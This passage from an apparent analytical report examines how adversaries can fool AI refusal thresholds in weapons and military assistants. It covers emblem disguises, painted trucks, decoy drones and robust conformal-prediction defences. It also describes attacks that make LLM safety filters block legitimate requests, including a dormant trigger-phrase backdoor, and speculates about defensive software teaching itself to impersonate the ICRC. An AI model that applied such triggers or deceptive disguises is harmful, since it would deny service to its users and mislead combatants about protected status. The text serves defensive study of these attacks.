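It is also unsettled whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Article 37 refers to the adversary's confidence and belief, and software has neither. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, though he thought the case for perfidy was stronger when false output led a human operator to cancel a strike. Two years later, he and his co-authors argued that the test should be whether the signal caused the other side to hold back. Otherwise, they warn, there would be a "compliance paradox", in which the machines that comply most reliably with protected signs are the easiest to exploit. Armies would then have a reason to build machines that ignore those signs.

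### Software that might learn to pose as the Red Cross

Software might learn to deceive an attacker without anyone planning it. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Wiese consider software that defends military networks and learns by trial and error. Its goal might be to minimise successful attacks, and many such programs can set up decoys. If attackers in its past data tended to leave the ICRC's systems alone, the software could learn to disguise the network it defends as one of them. This is a prediction, and Kwik and Wiese don't report an actual case.

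They conclude that the disguise would probably break the rule on emblems even if no human intended or foresaw the disguise. Perfidy would be harder to show, since purely defensive software doesn't normally kill, injure or capture anyone. Posing as an ordinary civilian network for defence alone would probably be lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the software could lawfully pose as an enemy network.

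An opposing cyber weapon that refused to attack protected networks would give a high refusal score to a network disguised as protected, and would not attack it. The false refusal would result from the weapon and the disguising program both working as their owners intended.

Kwik and Wiese recommend that developers restrict which identities the software may imitate, and that protected organisations adopt digital emblems that are hard to forge. The ICRC has developed one and tested it at a NATO centre's exercise. A refusal system could give a lot of weight to a verified emblem, but it couldn't treat a missing one as proof of a lawful target, because a real clinic might not have one.

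### Why legal rules do not protect a threshold

An engineer has to account for these deceptions even though some of them are illegal. Others are lawful, or might be, and can cause the same false refusals. An enemy may also break the law, and the defenders in the convoy scenario would be dead before any court could hear the case. Even then, prosecutors might struggle to prove intent. A state could claim that its software learned the trick by itself, and White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that testing such a claim would require access to the software and knowledge of how its developers designed it.

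Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, an enemy's violations do not release an attacker from its own obligations to civilians. If an enemy surrounds a target with real human shields, the attacker still may not launch a disproportionate strike and blame the enemy for the extra deaths. Kwik applies the same reasoning when an enemy deceives a machine, and says users must keep checking that their machines remain reliable.

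He limits that duty to deceptions that the user could foresee and identify. The limit protects an army fooled by a new and undetectable trick. It protects an army less when lawyers and journalists have already described that kind of deception publicly, because the army can hardly claim that it could not foresee it.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Armies already try to deceive image-recognition software. In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with bold white stripes or swirls over their usual green. Ukraine had begun to use AI-assisted drones, including the American-made Hornet, against supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Ukraine had been using the Hornet only since that spring, so the Russians responded within months.

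Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the dazzle paint on Russian trucks makes them look unlike the images on which developers trained the software. Its effect on the refusal score is unpredictable. The software may overlook the truck, mistake it for something else or recognise it anyway. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, suggests that a painted truck might not match well enough to reach the confidence required for a strike.

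A weapon that refused uncertain targets would hold fire, as the Russians presumably want, but one that attacked them would be worse. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a program trained to find military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. A weapon that attacks only vehicles it recognizes avoids unfamiliar ones, but this also means an enemy can defeat it by repainting a vehicle.

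Ukraine can retrain its software on pictures of painted trucks. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images, and that the Russians could then change the pattern and Ukraine would have to retrain again. The swirls appeared soon after the stripes. Newdick points out that stripes could also make a truck easier to find, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that and software could learn to treat the pattern as hostile.

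That would lower the refusal score for anything with a similar pattern. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), warns that software trained too aggressively on the stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. The Ukrainians would then have caused missed refusals by countering the Russians' attempt to cause false ones.

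The paint may not work. Marijan says it would offer little protection against thermal cameras, which detect the heat of an engine. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media (2026) that it would not stop his side from burning the trucks, and a Russian military blogger also doubted that it would affect modern software. There appear to be no public figures on how many painted trucks have escaped.

People also still decide whether to strike, at least officially. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab likewise describes battlefield drones as remotely piloted in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), though it expects AI to take on more of the work. A human operator can easily recognise a striped truck, so the paint could help mainly while software is searching for targets,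 before anyone has an order to give or refuse. These reports don't suggest that the drones have a refusal threshold, so the trucks are evidence of what armies will try, but not of how a weapon that can refuse would respond.

Russia has used cheaper materials for the same purpose. In 2023 it began putting old tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that this made it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify a plane.

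### Decoy drones

The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending against Ukraine. The estimate came from a Ukrainian electronics expert and an anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production. The anonymous source said one factory was building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. Some decoys contained only rags or foam, but all looked the same as armed drones on radar. One Ukrainian gunner said his unit learned which kind of drone it had hit only after shooting it down.

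Shooting down a decoy is lawful because it is military equipment, so its low refusal score is correct and the system hasn't missed a refusal. Decoys do harm by making defenders spend ammunition and reveal their positions, and more powerful missiles often follow once the air defences are exhausted. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Striking one would also be lawful but would waste the missile.

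Decoys can cause a machine that refuses when unsure to let every armed drone through. If most drones are decoys and the machine can't tell them apart, each drone is more likely to be harmless than armed. A machine that fired only at drones that were probably armed would then never fire. At the factory's ratio of one armed drone in five, firing at all of them is worthwhile if one armed drone would do more damage than five shots cost. Ukraine reached a similar conclusion and tried to stop every drone.

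That policy works because a mistaken shot at a decoy wastes only ammunition. It doesn't work for a weapon that targets vehicles on a road shared with civilians. If decoy trucks outnumbered real ones there, each extra shot could hit a passing car.

### Blocking legitimate users of a language model

An enemy could also use a language model's safety filter to deny service to the model's users. Most research on attacking these filters concerns jailbreaks, which lower the refusal score of a harmful request. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) shows that an attacker can also cause filters to reject harmless requests.

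In one type of attack, adding a short, innocent-looking text to users' requests caused Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety filter, to block more than 97% of legitimate requests. In another, tampering with the data used for further training caused a version of ChatGPT to refuse 78% of legitimate requests. The requests included mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, so the models had no reason to refuse them because of their subject matter.

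The attacker in these tests needed access to the user's software, a connected program or the training process. That access should be harder to get on a military network, though an insider or a careless supplier could provide it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was military. The percentages may not apply to newer filters, but any filter that can block a request can in principle block a legitimate one.

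Officers would soon notice an assistant that refused everything, but Zhang and his colleagues also describe a version of the attack that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears. An assistant with this fault could pass its tests and then fail on the day of an offensive. A model that refuses when unsure is no safer, because this attacker wants it to refuse.

Building models that refuse no military query, as EdgeRunner prefers, would remove the filter and so prevent the first type of attack, but not the second, through which an enemy can teach a model to refuse whether or not its developers wanted it to.

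### What the enemy needs to know

Few of these deceptions require the enemy to know the exact threshold. Beta's soldiers saw that the tank didn't shoot, but could not tell whether it had classified them as Red Cross staff or had failed to detect them. However, each time a machine fires or holds fire, it reveals which side of the threshold a case was on, so an enemy who can watch many engagements will learn roughly where the threshold is. This is most useful when a deception has to push a score past a fixed value, such as the number of civilians at which a weapon cancels a strike.

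Sending doubtful cases to a person would help with the striped trucks, although an enemy could respond by creating more doubtful cases than the reviewers can handle. Mathematical guarantees are possible when we know the limit on how far the enemy can move a score or how many cases it can alter, but we know of no such limit in any of the examples here.

| Deception | Enemy's aim | Means | Effect on the refusal score | Knowledge of the threshold |
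|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented civilians around a compound | Wrong refusal | Physical scene or sensor | Up | Useful: roughly how many civilians stop a strike |
| False medical convoy | Wrong refusal | Sensor and data | Up | Little: which protected signs the machine respects |
| Network disguised as the ICRC's | Wrong refusal | Data | Up | None: software could learn it by trial and error |
| Toys classified as rifles | Wrong compliance | Physical scene | Down | Little: how the recognition software responds |
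| Corrupted training data | Either | Data | Up or down | None, if the enemy can reach the data |
| Striped trucks | Wrong refusal or no detection | Physical scene | Unknown territory | None: a guess about the training images |
| Decoy drones | Wasted fire | Physical scene and sensor | Low, and correctly so | None |
| Text that triggers a safety filter | Wrong refusal | Text | Up | Useful: access to the filter or to its answers |
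| Jailbreaks | Wrong compliance | Text | Down | Useful: access to the model or to its answers |

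## Guarantees against manipulation of limited size

Conformal risk control gives a 5% guarantee because a new unlawful order is equally likely to take any rank among 200 scores. An enemy who lowers the new order's score breaks this assumption, because the 199 calibration scores stay the same. Robust conformal methods can restore the guarantee if engineers state a *manipulation budget*, an assumed limit on how far, or in how many cases, an enemy can alter the inputs. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on civilian photographs.

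### How a budget restores the guarantee

Suppose no permitted change can lower a refusal score by more than 0.5. Engineers then lower the threshold by 0.5, from 0.355 to −0.145. An unlawful order that would have scored at least 0.355 without interference still scores at least −0.145 with it, so the machine refuses it. Only 5% of unlawful orders would have scored below 0.355 without interference, so the machine accepts at most 5% of them. This limit holds however the enemy chooses the change, even if it knows the threshold. But false refusals rise from 36.1% to 55.8%, even if no enemy attacks.

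With a real program, the same change may move some scores much further than others. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe two ways to handle this. Engineers can work out the lowest score each calibration case could reach and choose the threshold from these. All the heavy computation then happens in advance, which suits a weapon that has seconds to decide. Alternatively, the machine can work out the highest score each new order might have had before any tampering, and refuse if that score reaches the original threshold. This is slower in use, but engineers can change the budget for each case.

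Most of this research concerns image classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The conformal threshold determines how many labels the set includes, and engineers choose it so that the right label is among them in, say, 90% of cases, a share called *coverage*. A weapon could hold fire whenever the set includes a protected class, such as an ambulance.

Larger sets therefore mean more false refusals. Suppose three of ten classes are protected, and the set for a lawful target contains the right label plus others picked at random. A set of two labels would include a protected class 33% of the time, and a set of five would include one 88% of the time. If every set contained every label, the system would refuse every target. Coverage is an average over all classes, so it may be lower for ambulances than for tanks.

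### Finding the limit by adding noise

Gendler and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in 2021, using randomized smoothing. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and averages their scores. If an enemy alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the altered image closely resemble those of the original, so the average cannot change much. After a standard transformation, the average changes by at most *r*/σ, where *r* is the size of the alteration to the image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ at 0.25 and *r* at 0.125, the limit is half a point. More noise lowers the limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

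The size of a change here is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value of every pixel.

This first method, by Gendler and colleagues, did not allow for the error that arises because a program can average only a finite number of noisy copies. According to Jeary and colleagues, later researchers found that the formal guarantee was invalid and corrected it. When Jeary and colleagues tested the corrected method with 1,024 copies per image, it was so cautious that it returned every possible label on all three of their image collections.

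*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) describes CAS, a method that gets a tighter limit from the same noisy copies by using the whole distribution of their scores instead of only the average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the copies of one image average 0.5. If half the copies score 0 and half score 1, a change with *r*/σ of 0.5 could lower the average to 0.31. If every copy scores almost exactly 0.5, the average can hardly move. A method that uses only the average has to assume in both cases that it could fall to 0.31.

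CAS returned smaller sets than Gendler's method at every budget tested, and its advantage grew with the budget. But the researchers used 10,000 noisy copies per image, probably more than a weapon could process while a vehicle drives past.

### Finding the limit from the network itself

Jeary and colleagues' method, VRCP, uses neural network verification software instead of noise. The software starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget, then calculates the range of possible results after each layer. The final range contains every score an enemy could produce, but it is often wider than necessary because small overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

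The researchers attacked the test images with a standard algorithm that searches for harmful changes within the budget. The target coverage was 90%. The table compares ordinary conformal prediction with the version of VRCP that checks each new image.

| Image collection | Budget | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, VRCP | Labels per set, ordinary | Labels per set, VRCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.03 | 87.8% | 98.6% | 1.7 | 4.5 |
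| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.02 | 89.0% | 97.1% | 6.7 | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.02 | 88.6% | 95.8% | 38.2 | 72.5 |

The attack lowered the ordinary method's coverage by at most about two percentage points. To make up for that, VRCP returned sets two to three times as large and exceeded the coverage target by 6 to 9 points. Some of this caution is needed to cover every possible attack, including stronger ones than the researchers tried, and the rest comes from the overestimates.

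The damage can be greater in other settings. In one test, a program predicted the total reward of players in a simulated game, and the attack could change each of the program's inputs by up to 0.04. The ordinary method's coverage fell to 74.5%. VRCP kept coverage above 96%, but its predicted ranges were about 65% to 75% wider.

Verification is also slow, taking about half a second per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100 with small networks. Jeary and colleagues expect the limits to be too loose to be useful on large networks.

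Engineers can instead build a network whose output cannot change faster than its input. If the network has a *Lipschitz constant* of 1, a change of size 0.02 in the image moves the output by at most 0.02, so this limit takes almost no time to compute. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Set to allow for changes of up to 0.02, with a coverage target of 90%, the method produced prediction sets that contained 111 labels on average and included the correct one 97.4% of the time. It took 0.012 seconds per image.

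Massena and colleagues also ran CAS at the same budget, and it returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAS, which had only 1,024 noisy copies per image instead of 10,000 and a much smaller set of images. However, the Lipschitz method still returned only about 119 labels when given a set of the same size.

A weapon that had to consider 111 possible identities for each vehicle would seldom fire, so even the better result is far from practical. An army would also have to train a new network, because the method needs one with a tight, known limit. Attention-based networks, including today's language models, generally have no such limit, so the method does not extend to a staff officer's assistant.

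### Measuring the damage without changing the threshold

An army might decide that the extra false refusals are unacceptable and keep its ordinary threshold. It could still use an audit described by Massena and colleagues to estimate how bad an attack might get. They take a fresh set of labelled cases, find the worst score each case could reach at a given attack budget, and count how many would then be on the wrong side of the threshold. A statistical correction allows for the limited number of cases. The resulting limit holds with a chosen probability for all budgets at once, so nobody has to pick one in advance.

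In the worked example, such an audit would show that the missed refusal rate could reach 8.2% if an enemy can lower scores by a quarter of a point, 12.6% at half a point and 25.9% at a full point. A commander could compare these figures with what intelligence officers know about the enemy's disguises.

The fresh cases are essential. Massena and colleagues found that Gendler and colleagues made a subtle mistake in an earlier version of this audit, and that the CAS paper repeated it. The mistake resembles overfitting, in which a program looks better than it is because researchers test it on data they used to build it.

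### A single noisy copy

Smoothing takes much less computation if the program needs only one noisy copy of each image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise once to every calibration image and once to each new image. Because they treat all images alike, the noise does not break exchangeability. They then limit how far an enemy can raise the error rate of the whole procedure, instead of how far it can move each score.

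To guarantee 95% under attack, engineers take the point below which 95% of a standard normal distribution lies, which is 1.645, and add *r*/σ. If that ratio is 0.5, the sum is 2.145, and 98.4% of the distribution lies below it. Engineers must therefore calibrate to an error rate of 1.6% instead of 5%, which allows 2 misses in 199 cases instead of 9. If the ratio is 1, the error rate must be 0.4%, and 199 cases are too few to support any threshold.

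The same problem probably explains the last row of the next table, which gives CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5 and a target of 90%. The second column gives the values from the formula, and the measured coverage is for unattacked images.

| Budget | Error rate needed without an attack | Measured coverage | Labels per set, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 8.1% | 92.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 96.6% | 3.7 |
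| 0.50 | 1.1% | 99.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 100% | 10 |

The researchers calibrated on about 205 images, enough to support an error rate of 0.5% but not 0.3%. The sets therefore jumped from about half the labels to all of them. More calibration images would probably have prevented this.

These sets were smaller at a budget of 0.25 than VRCP's were at 0.03. This may be partly because the smoothing researchers used a network trained on noisy images, while Jeary and colleagues did no training against attacks.

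The guarantee holds on average over the random noise. If a machine always used the same noise, an enemy who knew that noise could design a change to defeat the machine, so it has to draw new noise for every order. It may therefore refuse an order and then accept the same order a minute later. A commander could keep resubmitting an order until it went through, so the first answer would have to stand.

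Zargarbashi and colleagues also extended the method to conformal risk control, in the test that most closely resembles the problem of missed refusals. A program marked the parts of street photographs that might contain pedestrians, and the researchers set a 15% limit on the share of pedestrian pixels it could leave unmarked. Protection against changes of up to 0.06 raised the marked share of the average image from 18.9% to 25.2%, although pedestrians filled only 1.6%. A weapon that held fire whenever a marked area was within blast range would hold fire more often with this protection, in many cases when the marked area contained no pedestrians. The result comes from a single run with 100 calibration images.

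### Tampering with the data behind the threshold

An enemy could also tamper with the data that engineers use to train the program or set its threshold, rather than with the target, which researchers call *poisoning*. With 199 unlawful cases and nine allowed misses, the threshold is the tenth lowest score. If an enemy raises the scores of two of the lowest cases, the threshold moves up to the original twelfth lowest score, and the expected missed refusal rate rises from 5% to 6% (12/200).

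Engineers who suspect that up to two cases are false can allow seven misses instead of nine. At least eight of the ten lowest original scores remain, so the eighth lowest score in the altered set cannot be higher than the tenth lowest in the original. In the worked example, this precaution raises false refusals from about 36% to 40%. If an enemy could alter ten of the 199 cases, the only safe threshold would be one that refuses everything.

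The CAS paper solves a more general version of this problem by computer and tests the solution on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 150 calibration images. When an attacker changed two labels, coverage without protection fell from 89.7% to 85.9%. The protected threshold kept coverage at 90.1%, and the average set grew only from 1.4 to 1.6 labels. The paper also considers attackers who alter the images. Sets averaged 1.8 labels with protection against changes of up to 0.25 in three calibration images, and 7.3 labels with protection against the same changes in all of them.

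Poisoned training data needs a different defence because it changes the scoring program itself. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) divide the training data into parts and train one classifier on each, so one false image can corrupt only one classifier. Each label's score is the number of classifiers that vote for it. They divide the calibration data in the same way and calculate a threshold from each part. With five parts and a target of 95%, a label enters the final set if at least four of the five thresholds admit it. As with separate groups of orders, 199 unlawful cases would support at most ten parts at that target.

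Scholten and Günnemann also distinguish attacks that remove labels from a set from attacks that add them. If an attacker removes "ambulance" from a set, the weapon may fire on an ambulance, whereas adding it to the set for a tank makes the weapon hold fire. Allowing fewer misses protects only against removal. An enemy who wants refusals can slip lawful orders into the file of unlawful ones, which lowers the threshold, and allowing fewer misses would lower it further.

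A limit on poisoning is easier to justify than a limit on disguises, because an army can lock up its calibration files and record who has handled them. The limit on poisoning loses this advantage if engineers recalibrate on cases from the field, since an enemy who stages scenes would then supply some of the calibration data.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

An enemy may disguise most of its vehicles slightly and a few very well. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) covers both. In its model, every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change in any way. If ε is zero, the model reduces to the total variation bound for ordinary distribution shift.

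If ε is 0.5 and ρ is 3% in the worked example, leaving the threshold at 0.355 would let half a point of movement raise missed refusals to 12.6%. The arbitrary changes could add another 3 percentage points, for a total of 15.6%. To keep the total at 5%, engineers make three adjustments.

1. They set aside 3 of the 5 percentage points for the arbitrary changes, which leaves 2.
2. They find the score below which only 2% of unlawful orders fall, which is 2 − 2.054, or −0.054.
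3. They subtract ε, so the threshold becomes −0.554.

The machine then refuses 71.0% of lawful orders. The table shows how the cost depends on each part of the budget.

| ε | ρ | Refusal threshold | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.355 | 36.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | −0.145 | 55.8% |
| 0 | 3% | −0.054 | 52.1% |
| 0.5 | 3% | −0.554 | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 4% | −0.826 | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | −1.590 | 94.4% |
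| any | 5% | none | 100% |

Once ρ reaches 5%, the arbitrary changes could use up the whole allowance, and the system can meet the guarantee only by refusing everything. Below 5%, the data requirements grow as ρ rises. With ρ at 3%, 199 calibration cases allow three misses instead of nine. With ρ at 4.9%, engineers would need at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 they could allow no misses.

Because ρ is a share of unlawful orders, not of all orders, 5% is easier to reach than it seems. If 100 orders in every 100,000 are unlawful, an enemy reaches 5% by disguising five of them perfectly. An enemy can also create new cases, as in Kwik's story of toy turtles that made townspeople look armed. Adding ten staged scenes to the original 100 would bring ρ to 9%.

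A lower threshold also helps an enemy that wants the machine to refuse lawful attacks. At −0.554, the machine refuses 71.0% of them without any manipulation, and 85.4% if the enemy shifts the scores half a point toward refusal. The enemy might not have to use its disguises in combat. It could reveal a few effective ones so that the army adopts a larger manipulation budget, and the machine would then refuse more lawful attacks.

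Referring orders that fall between two thresholds to humans could again protect both error rates. With the same ε and ρ on both sides, the thresholds would be −0.554 and 2.554. The machine would then refer 70.5% of lawful orders, compared with 31.1% without an enemy, so humans would make most of the decisions.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on wildlife-camera photographs from new locations. Nobody had manipulated these photographs, but the change of location made them differ from the calibration images. With a suitable ε and ρ, the method reached its 90% target with sets of about 7 labels out of 182. However, the researchers identified the suitable values from the test results. An army would need labelled cases from the field to do the same, and the researchers leave estimating ε and ρ to future work.

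### Paint is a large change in pixels

All these guarantees depend on the budget, and the usual budgets are tiny. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. If the values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 lets an enemy change 26 colour values by one level each, in an image that may have 150,000 of them. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, more than twice the largest budget in the tests above.

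Suppose white stripes cover 50 pixels of a 32-by-32 image of a truck and change each colour value there by half of its range. The total change is 6.1, about 200 times the budget in the CIFAR-10 test of VRCP. In a higher-resolution image, the same stripes cover more pixels, so the total change is larger. Yet the stripes take only a few tins of paint, and Russian crews have already painted such stripes on real trucks. Moving a decoy into view, or civilians out of it, can change most of the image.

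Mathematical guarantees against small changes suit an enemy who has broken into a camera's data feed and wants to alter the images without anyone noticing. An enemy who uses paint to fool the machine has no reason to hide the change from people.

Guarantees for language models have a similar problem. They might cover an enemy's changes to a limited number of words, but they assume that these changes leave the right answer the same. Adding the word "not" to a lawful order can make it unlawful, which changes the right answer.

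A budget in physical terms would be more relevant, such as paint on up to a fifth of a vehicle's surface. Engineers could paint some trucks to measure how far such paint moves the score. If 99 randomly chosen patterns all moved it by less than half a point, they could be 95% sure that fewer than 3% of such patterns would move it by half a point or more. This would justify an ε of 0.5 and a ρ of 3% for patterns chosen at random, but an enemy tries many patterns and keeps the one that works best, so its trucks are not exchangeable with the engineers' trucks.

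Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, take a similar approach with digital images. They attack their own calibration images and choose the threshold from the results. For a target of 90%, their theory shows that coverage stays within a band such as 87% to 93% over a range of attack strengths. A stronger attack during calibration moves this range of strengths upwards without widening it. The result is an approximation for small attacks, so it does not cover the worst an enemy could do with paint.

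A budget on the score itself is easier to justify if engineers build the limit into the machine. They could compute the refusal score as a sum of contributions from several sensors and cap the camera's contribution at half a point. Then no paint scheme could lower the total by more than half a point. The cap would also limit how much a clear image could help, so the scores of lawful and unlawful orders would probably overlap more. It would not help against an enemy who fools every sensor at once, like the false medical convoy that also broadcast the right codes.

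Defenders of these methods can reply that a stated budget at least makes a supplier's claim testable. The CAS paper argues that defences without a proof easily fall to new attacks, whereas a proved limit holds against every attack within the budget. A buyer cannot easily test a promise that a weapon is "hardened against deception". If the supplier instead promises that no paint pattern covering up to a fifth of a truck will move the score by more than half a point, the buyer can paint a truck and try to disprove it. Precise claims like this have already let researchers find the errors in the first smoothing guarantee and in the early audits. A test could also show that the enemy can easily exceed the budget, and the army would then know that the 5% does not apply to that enemy.

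## What remains when the enemy's manipulation has no known limit

If an army cannot say how far an enemy can alter its machine's inputs, it has no manipulation budget, so the methods of the previous section do not give it a threshold. When the machine must decide every case itself, an enemy with no limit on manipulation can make the machine's two error rates add up to 100%. If the machine may abstain, some guarantees on wrong answers still hold, but the enemy can cause abstentions instead.

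### Why the two errors cannot both be small

Suppose the machine must either comply or refuse. Whatever rule it uses, there is some set of inputs that it refuses, which we can call A. Let L(A) be the probability that a lawful case falls in A and U(A) the probability that an unlawful case does. The false refusal rate is L(A) and the missed refusal rate is 1 − U(A), so

missed refusals + false refusals = 1 − (U(A) − L(A))

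By definition, U(A) − L(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance between lawful and unlawful cases, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus that distance. Deciding some inputs at random doesn't lower this minimum, because a randomized rule is an average of non-random rules. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

In the worked example the distance is 68.3%, so the error rates add up to at least 31.7%. A threshold of 1 achieves this minimum, with each error rate at 15.9%. In the smoke-filled city the distance is 27.4%, so the error rates add up to at least 72.6%.

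As *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out, the argument limits only the sum of the two error rates. In the worked example, it does not rule out a machine with 5% missed refusals and 26.7% false refusals, although the lowest false-refusal rate actually possible with 5% missed refusals is 36.1%.

If an enemy makes lawful and unlawful cases look exactly alike, the distance between them is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%. A machine that obeys only 5% of unlawful orders must refuse at least 95% of lawful ones, and it could do equally well by refusing 95% of all orders at random. Moving the threshold only changes how the total divides between the two errors. Calibrated confidence doesn't help either, because the correct probability is the same for every order.

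An enemy can replace an input with a genuine one from the other class, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that nobody can detect this attack. For example, soldiers could ride in a captured ambulance, or hackers could play a recording of a real medical convoy into a surveillance feed.

The limit depends on the inputs, not only on the score. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) explain in *Minimax Robust Detection* that processing data can make two distributions harder to tell apart, but never easier. If the score has lost information from the image, a better program can recover it.

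### An enemy who can push scores both ways

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, calculate how errors grow as the enemy becomes able to change scores by larger amounts. Suppose the enemy can move any score by up to ε, raising lawful scores and lowering unlawful ones. If the scores of a lawful and an unlawful case are within 2ε of each other, the enemy can give both cases the same score, and no rule can then distinguish them. Pydi and Jog pair off as many such cases as possible. If a share D of cases remains unpaired, the lowest possible average of the two error rates is (1 − D)/2. When ε is zero, D is the total variation distance.

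For two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold stays at the midpoint, which is 1 in the worked example. The best equal error rate is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds 1 − ε.

| ε | Best equal error rate | False refusals if missed refusals stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 36.1% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 95.0% |

When ε is 1, the enemy can make the two curves coincide by shifting both averages to 1. When ε is larger, the enemy can make the midpoint threshold worse than a coin toss, with error rates of 69.1% at an ε of 1.5. An enemy with only one of the two aims moves just one curve, so it must be able to shift that curve by 2 points to make them coincide.

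### Designing for the least favourable pair

Statisticians have studied such problems since 1965, when Peter Huber published a test that tolerates a share of arbitrary outliers. Fauß and colleagues describe the general method, in which designers first list every distribution that lawful cases might follow in the field, then do the same for unlawful cases. They look for the least favourable pair, the lawful and unlawful distributions that are hardest to tell apart, and use the best rule for that pair. This *minimax* test makes the worst possible error as small as it can be. With an ε of 0.5 in the worked example, the least favourable pair is N(0.5,1) and N(1.5,1).

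Huber also found the least favourable pair for an enemy who can choose a share of the cases and alter them in any way. If this enemy alters 10% of lawful cases and 10% of unlawful ones, the best equal error rate in the worked example rises from 15.9% to 25.9%. At about 34%, the two lists of distributions begin to overlap, so some distributions could describe either lawful or unlawful cases, and the minimax test is no better than a coin toss. If there is no limit on what the enemy can alter, every distribution is on both lists.

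If the lists are too long, the test may also work badly when the enemy is weak or absent, because it was designed for the worst case. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, reduce this problem for a related task, deciding whether a stream of observations has departed from normal. Their test adapts to the actual distribution of the observations, so it needs fewer of them when the departure is large. But designers must still state how much variation counts as normal, and the test isn't built to detect an enemy who stays within that range.

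### A guarantee for machines that may abstain

A program that may abstain can avoid the lower limit, because an abstention counts as neither compliance nor refusal. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this in *Beyond Perturbations* to prove a guarantee against an enemy who can alter inputs without limit. Their program learns from labelled cases that follow an ordinary distribution, P, and a batch of unlabelled cases from another distribution, Q, which the enemy may control. In *PQ learning*, the program must answer only a small share of Q cases wrongly and abstain on only a small share of P cases. There is no fixed limit on how often it may abstain on Q cases.

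The program needs the unlabelled cases because an enemy who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues trained programs to read eight handwritten letters. For each letter, they took an image that a program had misread and added 3,000 copies to the test, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing program that abstains when unsure, got the copies wrong because it assesses each image separately. A simple alternative trained a second program to distinguish test images from training images, and abstained on images that were clearly from the test. At a suitable setting, this kept errors low and rejected few ordinary letters.

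The guarantee itself comes from a more careful algorithm called *Rejectron*. With a target of 5%, it works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier that makes no mistakes on the labelled cases.
2. It looks for a rival classifier that also makes no mistakes on those cases, but disagrees with the first on as many of the unlabelled field cases as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than 5% of the field cases, it abstains wherever they disagree and returns to step 2 with the remaining cases.
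4. If no rival disagrees on more than 5%, it stops and answers the remaining cases with the first classifier.

The true rule is one of the possible rivals, since it also makes no mistakes on the labelled cases. When the search stops, the true rule disagrees with the classifier on at most 5% of the field cases, so the program answers at most 5% of them wrongly. Each round removes more than 5% of the field cases, so the search ends within 20 rounds. The rivals never disagree about a labelled case, so the program never abstains on one, and it seldom abstains on new cases of the same kind.

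With *n* labelled cases and *n* field cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both shares are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted rules are. It is the largest number of cases that they can label in every possible way. For a single threshold on a score, *d* is 1, and engineers would need about 12,000 labelled cases to keep both shares at 5% with 90% probability. For a linear rule that combines nine measurements, *d* is 10, and they would need about 145,000.

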